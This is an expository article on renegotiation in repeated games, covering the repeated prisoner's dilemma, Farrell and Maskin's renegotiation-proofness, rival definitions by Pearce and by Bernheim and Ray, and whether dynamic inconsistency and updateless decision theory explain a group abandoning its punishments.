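# Renegotiation as a Group's Failure to Keep Its Plan, and Whether Updateless Agents Would Renegotiate

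## How punishment sustains cooperation and how renegotiation undoes it

In game theory, renegotiation is a joint decision, made after play has begun, to replace the agreed plan for the rest of the game with one that everyone involved prefers. It matters in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice again and again and each is always tempted to cheat. Cooperation in such games usually rests on a threat to punish cheaters, but many punishments also hurt the players who inflict them. So once somebody has cheated, everyone may prefer to call the punishment off. Players who expect this have no reason to fear the punishment, and the cooperation that depended on it never starts.

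Economists worked through this problem in the late 1980s. It looks a lot like the way a person can make a good plan and then drop it when the time comes to carry it out. Since 2009, writers on the internet forum LessWrong have developed a theory of choice for agents that instead pick a whole plan in advance and keep to it whatever they later learn.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and no outside authority can hold them to a promise. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, use the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

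| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. If they play only once, both players therefore defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

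If the same two people play many times, the single-round game is called the stage game of a repeated game. If they know in advance how many rounds there will be, they still defect in every round. In the last round, there is no later play to influence, so both defect. In the round before it, both know they will defect in the last round whatever happens, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, a LessWrong post, goes through this for ten rounds. Theorists therefore usually study games with no known last round, most simply by letting the game go on forever.

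An endless stream of payoffs needs some method of adding up. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. A patient player has a δ close to 1. One can also read δ as the chance that there will be a next round at all. If a player receives g₁ in round one, g₂ in round two and so on, the player's average payoff is

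(1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) only rescales the sum, so that someone who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2. It also shortens calculations, because the average payoff of any stream equals (1 − δ) times this round's payoff plus δ times the average payoff from the next round on.

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete contingency plan: it prescribes a choice after every possible history, including histories that nobody expects to occur. Take the plan "cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected; after any defection, by anyone, defect forever." Suppose both players adopt it. Each then gets 2 in every round, for an average of 2. A player who cheats gets 3 this round. From the next round on the other player defects, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, for 0. The cheater's average payoff is

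(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 0 = 3(1 − δ).

A player gains nothing by cheating when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, when δ is at least 1/3. With δ = 0.9, a cheater averages 0.3, compared with 2 for honesty. With δ = 0.2, a cheater averages 2.4, so the threat is too weak to deter cheating. Waiting a few rounds before cheating makes no difference, because the player faces the same comparison in every round.

### Subgame-perfect equilibrium and the folk theorem

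That calculation assumed that the punishment would happen. But a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game can rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out, as in an example from the LessWrong post on folk theorems. A hundred players each set a dial between 30 and 100, and all of them endure a temperature equal to the average setting. They all play 99, under the rule that if anyone departs from 99, everyone plays 100 forever. This is a Nash equilibrium because a player who cares about the long run gains nothing by departing alone. Once somebody has departed, though, each punisher would do better to turn their own dial down to 30, since that would lower the average from 100 to 99.3 and there is no worse punishment to fear.

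Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring the equilibrium to be subgame-perfect. This means that no single player gains by departing from the strategies after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing any defection with permanent defection meets this requirement when δ is at least 1/3. Before any defection, the calculation above applies. After one, each player expects the other to defect in every future round whatever happens, so neither gains by cooperating alone, which would yield −1 instead of 0.

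How much can threats of this quality support? Nearly everything, if the players are patient. Game theorists knew results of this kind in the 1950s, before anyone had published them, hence the name "folk theorem". To state one exactly takes two definitions. Player i's minimax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold player i down when player i responds as well as possible; rescale payoffs so that this level is 0 for everyone. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by some mixture of the stage game's outcomes, for instance by alternating between two of them. Write V* for the set of feasible pairs (v₁, v₂) with v₁ > 0 and v₂ > 0. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the following for two players:

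For every (v₁, v₂) in V*, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs v₁ and v₂ whenever δ < 1 is close enough to 1.

In the equilibrium their proof constructs, the players follow a path that yields v₁ and v₂. If either departs from it, they hold each other to the minimax level for a set number of rounds and then return to the path. Any departure during those rounds restarts the punishment. With three or more players, the theorem also requires the set V* to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the group can reward those who punish without rewarding the player they are punishing. This condition fails in Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a three-player game in which everyone always receives the same payoff. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game gives the players less than 1/4, although any two of them can hold the third to 0.

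In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimax payoff is already 0, because a player facing a defector can defect too. Both players also get 0 in the one-round equilibrium, so the threat of defecting forever, which the economist James Friedman had analysed before Fudenberg and Maskin, is enough to support every pair in V*. That set includes (2, 2), but also pairs with low payoffs for both players, such as (0.1, 0.1), and lopsided pairs in which one player averages almost 8/3 and the other almost 0.

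### What happens when the players can keep talking

The usual explanation for how players avoid bad equilibria, when so many equilibria are available, is that they talk before the game starts and settle on a good one. The bad equilibria then serve only as threats. Ray (2006), in lecture notes also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, points out that this assumes the players talk once and then end the conversation, so that when someone deviates they carry out the punishment without discussing it again. He asks what happens if they cannot end the conversation.

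Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma has just defected. Under the agreed plan, both players now defect forever, which is worth 0 to each. One of them proposes that they overlook the defection and go back to cooperating, which is worth 2 to each, so both prefer it. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it only rules out profitable departures by one player at a time, and here both depart together.

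Then go back to the moment before the defection, and let both players expect such a restart. A cheater now gets 3 this round and 2 in every round after it, which averages

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 2 = 3 − δ.

That exceeds 2 for every δ below 1, because the cheater gains one extra unit once and is never punished. With δ = 0.9, cheating yields an average of 2.1, compared with 0.3 under permanent punishment. More patience shrinks the average gain but never turns it into a loss, so the threat deters nobody, and the other player can make the same calculation. Vowing to be strict next time doesn't help, because the two players will renegotiate again then.

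This argument looks circular, because a restart is attractive only if cooperation would hold after it, and the calculation has just shown that cooperation would not hold if every defection leads to a restart. Farrell and Maskin direct the same objection at defenders of permanent punishment, who say that cooperation is sustainable because mutual defection is a credible threat. But players who believe that cooperation is sustainable will not give it up merely because one of them cheated once, whatever they agreed beforehand. Whichever step one starts from, permanent mutual defection cannot sustain cooperation between players who are always free to talk and who take every improvement open to both.

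Ray has an example that avoids the circle altogether, because it ends after two rounds. In each round both players pick A, B or C:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both play B, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds if both play C, so either outcome can occur in the last round without a threat to enforce it. Both playing A is the best outcome, at 4 each, but a player can get 5 by switching to B. The players can sustain A in the first round by agreeing to play B in the second if both complied and C if somebody cheated. Cheating gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so the agreement holds when δ is at least 1/2. If the players can talk again before the second round, this agreement fails. After a defection,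 it calls for C, which gives them 1 each, but B gives them 3 each and is just as self-enforcing, so they will pick B. Cheating in the first round then goes unpunished, and the best they can do is 3 each in both rounds. The freedom to make a mutually beneficial change in the second round therefore lowers each player's first-round payoff from 4 to 3.

Renegotiation is a problem for punishments that hurt everyone. But Farrell and Maskin also show that some punishments do not hurt the injured player, who then has no reason to cancel them, and that such punishments can support cooperation in many games, including this prisoner's dilemma.

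### Plans abandoned when their time comes

Economists call a judgment ex ante if someone makes it before play begins, and ex post if someone makes it after part of the play has happened. Ex ante, an agreement is worth 2 to each player if both expect a breach to be punished permanently, and 0 if both expect every breach to be forgiven. Ex post, after a defection, the ranking reverses, because punishing is worth 0 to each player and restarting, if it works, is worth 2.

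Dynamic inconsistency is the general name for this situation, in which the plan that is best ex ante is no longer the one the planner prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Mankiw (2006), in *Time Inconsistency*, gives the example of a parent who announces a punishment for breaking a rule, to get good behaviour. If the child breaks the rule anyway, the parent is tempted to forgive, because punishing is unpleasant for the parent too. A child who understands this has little reason to respect the rule.

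Dynamic inconsistency can also come from how people discount the future. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, credits Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, with the idea that this discounting is why people need to bind themselves. Unless the weights on later rewards shrink by a constant proportion each period, a person's ranking of two rewards can flip just because both have come closer. This may happen to someone who resolves at night to get up early but prefers another ten minutes in bed when the alarm rings. It doesn't happen to the players in the prisoner's dilemma, because their weights, 1, δ, δ² and so on, shrink by a constant proportion and their tastes never change.

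Their trouble is closer to the one in Kydland and Prescott (1977), *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best for the government to build dams and levees. If people knew that the government would never build them, they would stay away. But they know that it will, so they build houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees. Kydland and Prescott write society's objective as S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), where the x's are the citizens' decisions in periods one and two and the π's are the government's. Since citizens look ahead, x₁ depends on what they expect π₂ to be. By period two, x₁ is fixed, so a government that then picks the best π₂ leaves out the effect that the expectation of π₂ had on x₁, which may have been the whole point of the plan. This can happen even if the government is far-sighted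 and clear about its goals. A punishment in a repeated game has the same problem, because it is useful for deterring cheating, but players have to carry it out only after someone has cheated anyway.

Mankiw's remedy is to take away the planner's discretion through a credible commitment to a fixed rule. Two players with nobody to enforce their agreement lack that option. The remedy from LessWrong is a different kind of planner, an updateless agent, which follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior beliefs, whatever it has since observed. A policy here is a complete rule specifying what to do after each possible observation, the counterpart in decision theory of a strategy in a repeated game. An updateless agent can therefore act differently after different observations, but it does not choose a new policy because of them.

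*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), which first stated the idea of an updateless agent, illustrates it with a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. An updateless agent still pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100, assuming a perfect predictor).

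LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. After a small theft, following through would take effort and gain her nothing, so subgame perfection rules out the threat. An updateless Alice follows through, provided that people rarely steal from someone who does, because a policy of retaliating can be worth having if she seldom has to act on it.

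Alice has to overcome her own preference, but the two players in the prisoner's dilemma do not, because while one of them defects, defecting is also best for the other. Neither would end the punishment alone, so it ends only if they abandon the plan together. *Dynamic Games*, Ray's annotated list of his papers, includes a 1989 article written with Douglas Bernheim whose title, *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*, treats consistency as a property of the group. Is cancelling the punishment, then, a failure of the group's rationality, like the parent's failure, even though every member acts sensibly at every step? And would updateless agents, who keep to the policy that was best before play began, avoid it?

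## The view that players will always cancel a punishment that hurts them all

Farrell and Maskin base their argument on the negotiations that are supposed to lead players to a good equilibrium in the first place. Nobody can enforce what the players agree, so they can only agree on a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Competent negotiators will not settle for one that is Pareto-dominated, meaning worse for everyone than another they could have agreed on.

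After somebody defects, the players still face the same infinite game they faced at the start, so the same deals are available. If they could avoid a Pareto-dominated deal before the first round, they can also avoid one after a defection. A punishment that hurts them both is a Pareto-dominated deal, so on this view they will replace it.

Much depends on how far past play can influence what players do next. If it had no influence, on the grounds that the remaining game hasn't changed, a defection would have no consequences and repetition could never support cooperation. A continuation is whatever an equilibrium prescribes from some point on. Subgame perfection allows past play to lead a whole group into a continuation that every member dislikes, because it rules out only departures by one player at a time. Farrell and Maskin take a position in between. They allow past play to determine which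 continuation the players follow when one is better for player 1 and another is better for player 2, so threats remain possible, but not to make them follow a continuation when both would prefer another.

Bernheim and Ray independently reached much the same idea in a 1989 article. They require that an equilibrium never prescribe actions that the players would jointly wish to renegotiate. An alternative counts only if it is itself safe from later deviation and renegotiation, since otherwise players would abandon their agreement for one that would not last.

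In a game with a known last round, one can apply this requirement by working backward. In the last round, the players choose among the one-round equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated. In the round before, they can use only those as rewards and punishments, and they again discard whatever is Pareto-dominated, and so on back to the first round. In an example from Ray's lecture notes, this has the strange result that lending collapses periodically even though nobody has defaulted. A lender makes a loan in every round, and the borrower faces only a fixed penalty for defaulting, so without further threats the borrower repays only small loans. The lender can also dictate which of two projects the borrower invests in. The borrower earns more from project A, and the lender doesn't care which is used. Because the lender gains nothing by relenting, the threat to insist on project B after a default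 survives renegotiation, and it supports larger and larger loans as one counts back from the last round. But project B cannot absorb more than a certain amount of money. Once the loans exceed that amount, switching to B would shrink the loan and cost the lender interest, so both would cancel the threat. One round further back, the loan therefore drops to its original small size, and the build-up starts over.

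An infinitely repeated game has no last round to reason backward from, so the definition of a credible deal becomes circular. A deal's credibility depends on whether the players would later renegotiate it, and that depends on which other deals are credible. Bernheim and Ray write of "serious conceptual difficulties" with this circularity, and economists have tried several ways to resolve it.

### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

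Farrell and Maskin start with a minimal test that compares an equilibrium only with itself:

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation of it is worse for both players than another continuation of the same equilibrium.

Bernheim and Ray use the same test under the name "internal consistency". It rests on the idea that players who agreed on an equilibrium must regard every part of it as available. If the equilibrium now gives them a continuation worth 0 each, but would have given them one worth 2 each after a different history, they can behave as if that other history had happened. Permanent punishment in the prisoner's dilemma fails the test for this reason.

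Plenty of bad arrangements pass, though. If two players defect in every round whatever happens, their equilibrium has only one continuation, so there is nothing to compare it with. They would still be glad to swap it for cooperation if they knew a credible way to support cooperation. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a second test:

A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if no continuation of it is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

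Every repeated game of the kind they study has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, because players can repeat a one-round Nash equilibrium forever. Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

### What a punishment must do to survive

Take a pair of agreed average payoffs (v₁, v₂) in V*, the set of feasible pairs that give each player more than the minimax payoff. An action pair a is one choice for each player in the stage game, possibly a random one. Write gᵢ(a) for what player i gets from it. Write cᵢ(a) for player i's cheating payoff, the most that player i could get by responding as well as possible to the other player's half of a. Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 is then:

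Suppose there are action pairs a¹ and a² such that, for each player i and the other player j, cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ. Then, for every δ < 1 close enough to 1, the repeated game has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium with average payoffs v₁ and v₂. Conversely, all weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs meet these conditions, with ≤ in place of <.

The pair a¹ is the punishment for player 1, whose best response yields less than the agreement did (c₁(a¹) < v₁). Player 2 earns at least as much while punishing as under the agreement (g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂), and so has no reason to accept an offer to call the punishment off.

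In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, let a¹ be the pair in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. Player 1 gets −1 and could get at most 0 by defecting too, which is below 2. Player 2 gets 3. Under the full plan, both players cooperate until one defects. The cheater then does penance by cooperating for one round while the injured player defects, and then both cooperate again. If the cheater refuses, the penance starts again in the next round. If the injured player fails to punish, that player must do penance instead.

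With δ = 0.9, the average payoffs at the start of the penance are

- cheater: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7
- injured player: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1

Defecting from cooperation is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.83, which is less than 2. Refusing the penance is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, which is less than 1.7. If the cheater suggests skipping the penance and returning to cooperation, the injured player declines, because they would get 2 instead of 2.1.

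Other games may need a longer punishment. Farrell and Maskin choose a number of rounds t large enough that

t × gᵢ(aⁱ) + (player i's highest possible payoff) < (t + 1) × vᵢ,

so that one round of cheating followed by t rounds of punishment adds up to less than t + 1 rounds of the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma one round is enough, since 3 − 1 = 2 and two rounds of cooperation yield 4. As a punishment runs its course, the cheater's prospects rise towards vᵢ while the injured player's prospects either fall towards vⱼ or stay there. At no point would both prefer to be at another point of the plan.

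To prove the converse, we can take any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium with payoffs v₁ and v₂ and consider the continuation that is worst for player 1. If several are equally bad, we choose the one that is best for player 2. Cheating in the first round of this continuation can't lead to anything worse for player 1, so player 1 will go along only if the payoff from cheating in that round is no higher than the value of the continuation, which is itself no higher than v₁. Player 2 must get at least v₂ from the continuation as a whole, because otherwise (leaving ties aside) both players would prefer the original agreement. Player 2, the punisher, must also get at least v₂ in the first round, so a promise of later compensation is not enough. If the first round gave player 2 less than the continuation's average, the rest of the continuation would be better for player 2 than the whole. Since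 no continuation may be better for both players than another, the rest would be no better for player 1, and we would have chosen it instead.

Farrell and Maskin's proof that the conditions are sufficient contains a mistake, which went uncorrected in print for thirty years. The mistake doesn't matter when the players can reach v₁ and v₂ by repeating a single action pair, as they can with mutual cooperation. Otherwise they have to alternate between action pairs, and the rest of the plan must never be worse for both players at one date than at another. Farrell and Maskin thought that the players could always get the payoffs they needed for this by randomising independently. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gives a game with two choices per player in which independent randomising can't produce the payoffs needed to support agreed payoffs of 5/2 and 1. The players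 would have to coordinate their random choices, and the model includes no public coin toss for doing so.

Günther repaired the proof and concluded that the original conditions were sufficient. The later journal article, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019), instead proves the result under "slightly more demanding" conditions. The correction affects only the half of the theorem that gives conditions for cooperation to survive. Farrell and Maskin's proof of the other half, which shows renegotiation destroying cooperation, still stands.

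### How much cooperation patient players keep

In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment just described holds a cheater to 0 and gives the injured player 3. Every payoff pair in V* gives each player more than 0 and less than 3, so this punishment supports all of them, including the lopsided ones.

Farrell and Maskin did not see this at first. They acknowledge in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), a short reply, that early versions of notes circulated in 1983 and 1984 had made a claim to the contrary. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the players can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome with punishments that always profit the punisher. Cooperation doesn't even require more patience than before. The cheater's average payoff at the start of a one-round penance is 3δ − 1, so cheating is worth

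3(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1),

which is no more than 2 exactly when δ is at least 1/3. Permanent mutual defection deters cheating from the same value of δ upward, if the players would really carry it out. Two people who know they will renegotiate whenever it suits them both therefore lose nothing in this game, provided that they choose the right punishment.

Farrell and Maskin regard the prisoner's dilemma as unusual in that the injured player can push the cheater down to the minimax payoff while earning more than under any agreement in V*. Most punishments also hurt the punisher, as when a firm starts a price war.

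Suppose two firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce (a Cournot duopoly). Production costs nothing, and if the firms sell X units in total, the price is 2 − X. Their joint profit is highest, at 1, when X = 1. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any division of that profit that leaves both with something. Suppose they agree that firm 1 gets only a small share v₁ and firm 2 gets 1 − v₁. To punish firm 1, firm 2 must produce so much that firm 1 can't earn v₁ even with its best response. But this also lowers the price firm 2 receives, and firm 2 will want to stop punishing unless it still earns at least 1 − v₁.

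If firm 1's share is 1/9, firm 2 can only just punish it and still earn as much as the agreement would give firm 2. If firm 2 sells 4/3 units and firm 1 sells nothing, the price is 2/3 and firm 2 earns 8/9. Firm 1's best response would be to sell 1/3 of a unit, which would lower the price to 1/3 and earn firm 1 1/9. If firm 1's share were smaller, firm 2 would have to sell more to punish it, and would earn less than 8/9 when the agreement would give it more than 8/9. Each firm must therefore get more than 1/9 of the joint profit, or the agreement won't survive.

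If the same firms compete on price instead (Bertrand duopoly), customers buy from whichever is cheaper. A firm that charges any definite price can lose all its customers to a rival charging a hair less, so a punisher with a definite price never earns more than the cheater could earn by undercutting it. Only random prices will do. Farrell and Maskin let firm 2 draw its price from a range that ends at the monopoly price of 1, with probabilities that give firm 1 the same expected profit π wherever in the range it undercuts. (They assume throughout that players can see afterwards how an opponent randomised.) Firm 2 then earns π(1 − log π), where log is the natural logarithm. Set π equal to v₁ and require firm 2 to earn more than its agreed share of 1 − v₁. The condition becomes

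v₁(2 − log v₁) > 1,

so each firm needs more than about 0.318 of the joint profit. A 20–80 split is safe from renegotiation if the firms compete on quantity, but not if they compete on price.

Farrell and Maskin's most extreme case is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. In the one-round equilibrium, each player picks each option with equal probability and gets 1/3 on average. They could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning, and by the folk theorem patient players can sustain that if they never renegotiate.

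Now try to punish player 1. Player 2 picks each option with some probability, and player 1 can always play whatever beats player 2's most likely pick. Player 1 then wins with the probability of that pick. Player 2 can't win more often than that, because whatever player 1 does, only one of player 2's options beats it. So player 2 never earns more by punishing than player 1 could earn by resisting. In the notation of Theorem 1,

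v₁ ≥ c₁(a¹) ≥ g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂,

and the same argument with the players exchanged gives v₂ ≥ v₁. Both players therefore get the same payoff in every continuation. If one continuation gave them 0.5 each and another 0.4 each, they would abandon the second, so all continuations must be worth the same. But then nothing a player does now affects what comes later. Without any punishment to fear, the players are stuck at 1/3 each, however patient they are.

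Renegotiation thus destroys cooperation in some games but leaves it intact in others, depending on whether an injured player can do well while hurting the cheater.

Total collapse is rare, however. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, point out that slightly changing the payoffs of the stone-scissors-paper game restores an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in generic two-player games, roughly all those whose payoffs do not line up in some special way. Their proof uses Theorem 1 as Farrell and Maskin first stated it. An efficient agreement may still be lopsided, since efficiency means only that no change would make both players better off, and the patience required varies from game to game. With three or more players, Farrell and Maskin doubt that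 their definitions are the right ones, since a smaller coalition could strike a deal of its own.

### Rival definitions

The figures so far all come from the weak test. The strong test gives a different answer for both duopolies when players are patient:

| Game | Weakly renegotiation-proof | Strongly renegotiation-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | every pair in V* | every efficient pair in V*, including (2, 2) |
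| Quantity competition, joint profit of 1 | each firm gets more than 1/9 | each firm gets more than 1/4 |
| Price competition, joint profit of 1 | each firm gets more than about 0.318 | no such equilibrium |
| Modified stone-scissors-paper | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

For firms that compete on quantity, the strong test rules out any punishment that wastes joint profit. Firm 2 can therefore sell at most 1 unit while it punishes firm 1, and firm 1 could respond by selling half a unit at a price of 1/2, for a profit of 1/4. Under price competition, every useful punishment involves random prices, which waste some joint profit, so no equilibrium passes the test.

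A wasteful punishment can pass the strong test in other games. In another of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms choose how to advertise, and one option is a dirty campaign that turns a rival's heavy advertising against the rival. As punishment, the cheater must advertise heavily while the injured firm runs the dirty campaign. The cheater gets −2 and the injured firm gets 2 in those rounds, for a total of 0, when they could have shared 3. But no weakly renegotiation-proof agreement gives the injured firm more than 2, so the cheater has nothing better to offer it. Every division of the 3 between (1, 2) and (2, 1) is strongly renegotiation-proof.

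Farrell and Maskin concede that the strong test may be too strict. An equilibrium fails it if any weakly renegotiation-proof alternative is better for both players, even if they would not trust that alternative. Bernheim and Ray instead let a set of agreements survive a challenge from another set if it can challenge that set in turn, directly or through a chain of other sets. Under this rule, at least one set always survives. Farrell and Maskin doubt whether the rule would reassure two players in the middle of a painful punishment.

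Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, rejects the weak test itself. He allows an equilibrium to contain a continuation that is worse for everyone than another part of it. Two players in a punishment phase that hurts them both might consider returning to the beginning of the plan as if nobody had cheated. But that plan includes the same punishment. If they cancel it now because starting over is better for both, they will cancel it next time for the same reason, so the plan would not deter anyone and there is no point in restarting it. Under Pearce's rule, players will not renegotiate to an equilibrium if, after some history, they would all want to renegotiate back to its beginning.

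Pearce's definition still rules out punishments that hurt the players more than necessary. As Farrell and Maskin describe it, an agreement fails if some part of it is worse for everyone than the worst part of another self-sustaining agreement. Permanent mutual defection fails in the prisoner's dilemma because it leaves both players with 0, while the one-round penance never leaves either with less than 1.7 when δ = 0.9.

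Patient players don't need to hurt themselves much to deter cheating. A one-time gain adds only (1 − δ) times its size to a player's average payoff, so a punishment only has to lower that average by slightly more. Farrell and Maskin report that the welfare lost to renegotiation under Pearce's definition vanishes as δ approaches 1. In the stone-scissors-paper game, that would bring the players close to 1/2 each, while the weak test holds them at 1/3. *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) develops a related idea for symmetric games, in which a player can credibly object to a continuation with a low payoff if some other self-enforcing agreement never leaves any player that badly off.

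Both sides accept that a punishment deters nobody if everyone expects the players to cancel it. Farrell and Maskin conclude that the original agreement was never credible. Pearce concludes instead that the offer to restart isn't credible, so the players have no reason to accept it. His players have to recognize that whatever they do now, they would also do after the next defection, whereas a player in Farrell and Maskin's account can propose to overlook the offence "just this once".

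Neither side explains how the players would negotiate. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, object that restricting players to efficient agreements by axiom is "tantamount to assuming the conclusion", and they model the bargaining instead. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, also add a bargaining stage. In their model, a norm can sustain even a bad equilibrium, because the players can punish anyone who proposes leaving it.

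## The view that renegotiation is dynamic inconsistency in a group

On this view, a group that cancels a punishment fails in the same way as a person who drops a diet on the second day. Both chose the plan because it was the best they could find, and both knew what it would require of them. When the time comes, both prefer to do something else. The parts of the comparison line up like this:

| | A person | A group |
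|---|---|---|
| Who plans | the person today | the players before the first round |
| The plan | a schedule of eating, saving or work | the agreed equilibrium, including its punishments |
| The moment of temptation | the day an unpleasant part comes due | the punishment phase |
| What counts as better | whatever the person now prefers | whatever every player now prefers |
| Giving in | reconsidering | renegotiating |

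Ray traces both the agreement and its cancellation to "collective rationality", the assumption that players who can talk to each other will settle on something good for all of them. Such a group lacks "collective dynamic consistency", a phrase from the title of Bernheim and Ray's paper.

### Changing tastes and the effect of expectations

Plans can become dynamically inconsistent for two quite different reasons, and only one of them fits renegotiation.

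In Strotz's model, a person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, and the weight on each day depends on how far away that day is. Suppose someone has 120 units of food for three days and counts the current day twice as much as any later day. If utility is logarithmic, the best plan on day one is to eat 60, then 30, then 30. On day two, the person counts day two double, and so splits the remaining 60 into 40 and 20. The plan changes because the weight on day two has risen relative to day three, even though no new information has arrived and nobody else is involved. Strotz says these relative weights must change over time unless the weights shrink at a constant rate.

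Kydland and Prescott hold the objective fixed. They contrast their problem with an earlier one of Robert Pollak's, in which successive generations have different preferences. Recall that society's objective is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), where the x's are the citizens' decisions and the π's the government's. Let X₁ and X₂ be the functions that give the citizens' decisions. A government that waits until period two and then does its best chooses π₂ so that

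∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The plan that is best ex ante has to satisfy a longer condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect that expecting π₂ had on what citizens did in period one. By period two, that effect is in the past. Patents are an example. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would have had less reason to invent.

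Punishment is like the patent example, with x₁ as a player's decision whether to cheat and π₂ as the group's decision whether to punish. The punishment, mutual defection, hurts both players when it happens, so all of its value lies in the extra term, its effect on x₁. Because the players' tastes never change, both would already agree before the first round that if a defection occurred, forgiving it would be better from then on than punishing it.

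One way to tell the two causes apart is to remove other people's expectations. The person with 120 units of food would depart from the plan even alone on an island. But a threat that potential cheaters could never learn of would deter nobody, so a group would have no reason to adopt it. The problem can also arise without any conflict of tastes. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households.

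Kydland and Prescott's government still differs from a group of players. The government makes the policy and the citizens respond to it, whereas players in a repeated game do both. Each player decides whether to cheat, and then the players decide together whether to punish.

### One test for a person and a group

Economists often treat a person's successive selves as separate players, each controlling one day. Subgame perfection then guarantees only that no single day's self gains by departing from the plan alone. It allows a person to stay in a bad pattern that today's self and all later selves would prefer to leave together, just as it allows two players to defect forever.

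Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning by one person needs something stricter than subgame perfection, and uses the same general concept for renegotiation-proofness in a group. This concept draws on an idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it sorts all plans into those that will last and those that won't, and a plan fails only if the planner would at some point abandon it for one that will last.

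The economist Narayana Kocherlakota went in the other direction and carried renegotiation-proofness back to a single person. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Reconsideration-Proofness*, considers a decision-maker who lives forever and whose preferences are inconsistent over time. As Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, sets out the definition, a strategy has to meet three conditions:

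- It is subgame-perfect.
- It is worth the same to the decision-maker after every history.
- No other strategy that meets the first two conditions is worth more.

The second condition plays the same role as weak renegotiation-proofness. If the strategy were worth less after one history than after another, the decision-maker would switch to the better continuation.

In one of Kocherlakota's examples, a person chooses a number x between 0 and 1 every day and gets a payoff of x − x′ for that day, where x′ is the next day's choice. We can think of x as indulgence, which is pleasant today but unpleasant to anticipate. The best plan on day one is to indulge fully today and never again. Its average payoff is 1 − δ, or 0.1 if δ = 0.9. The person could try to support this plan by threatening themselves with full indulgence forever after any lapse. No single day's self then gains by lapsing, so the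 plan is subgame-perfect.

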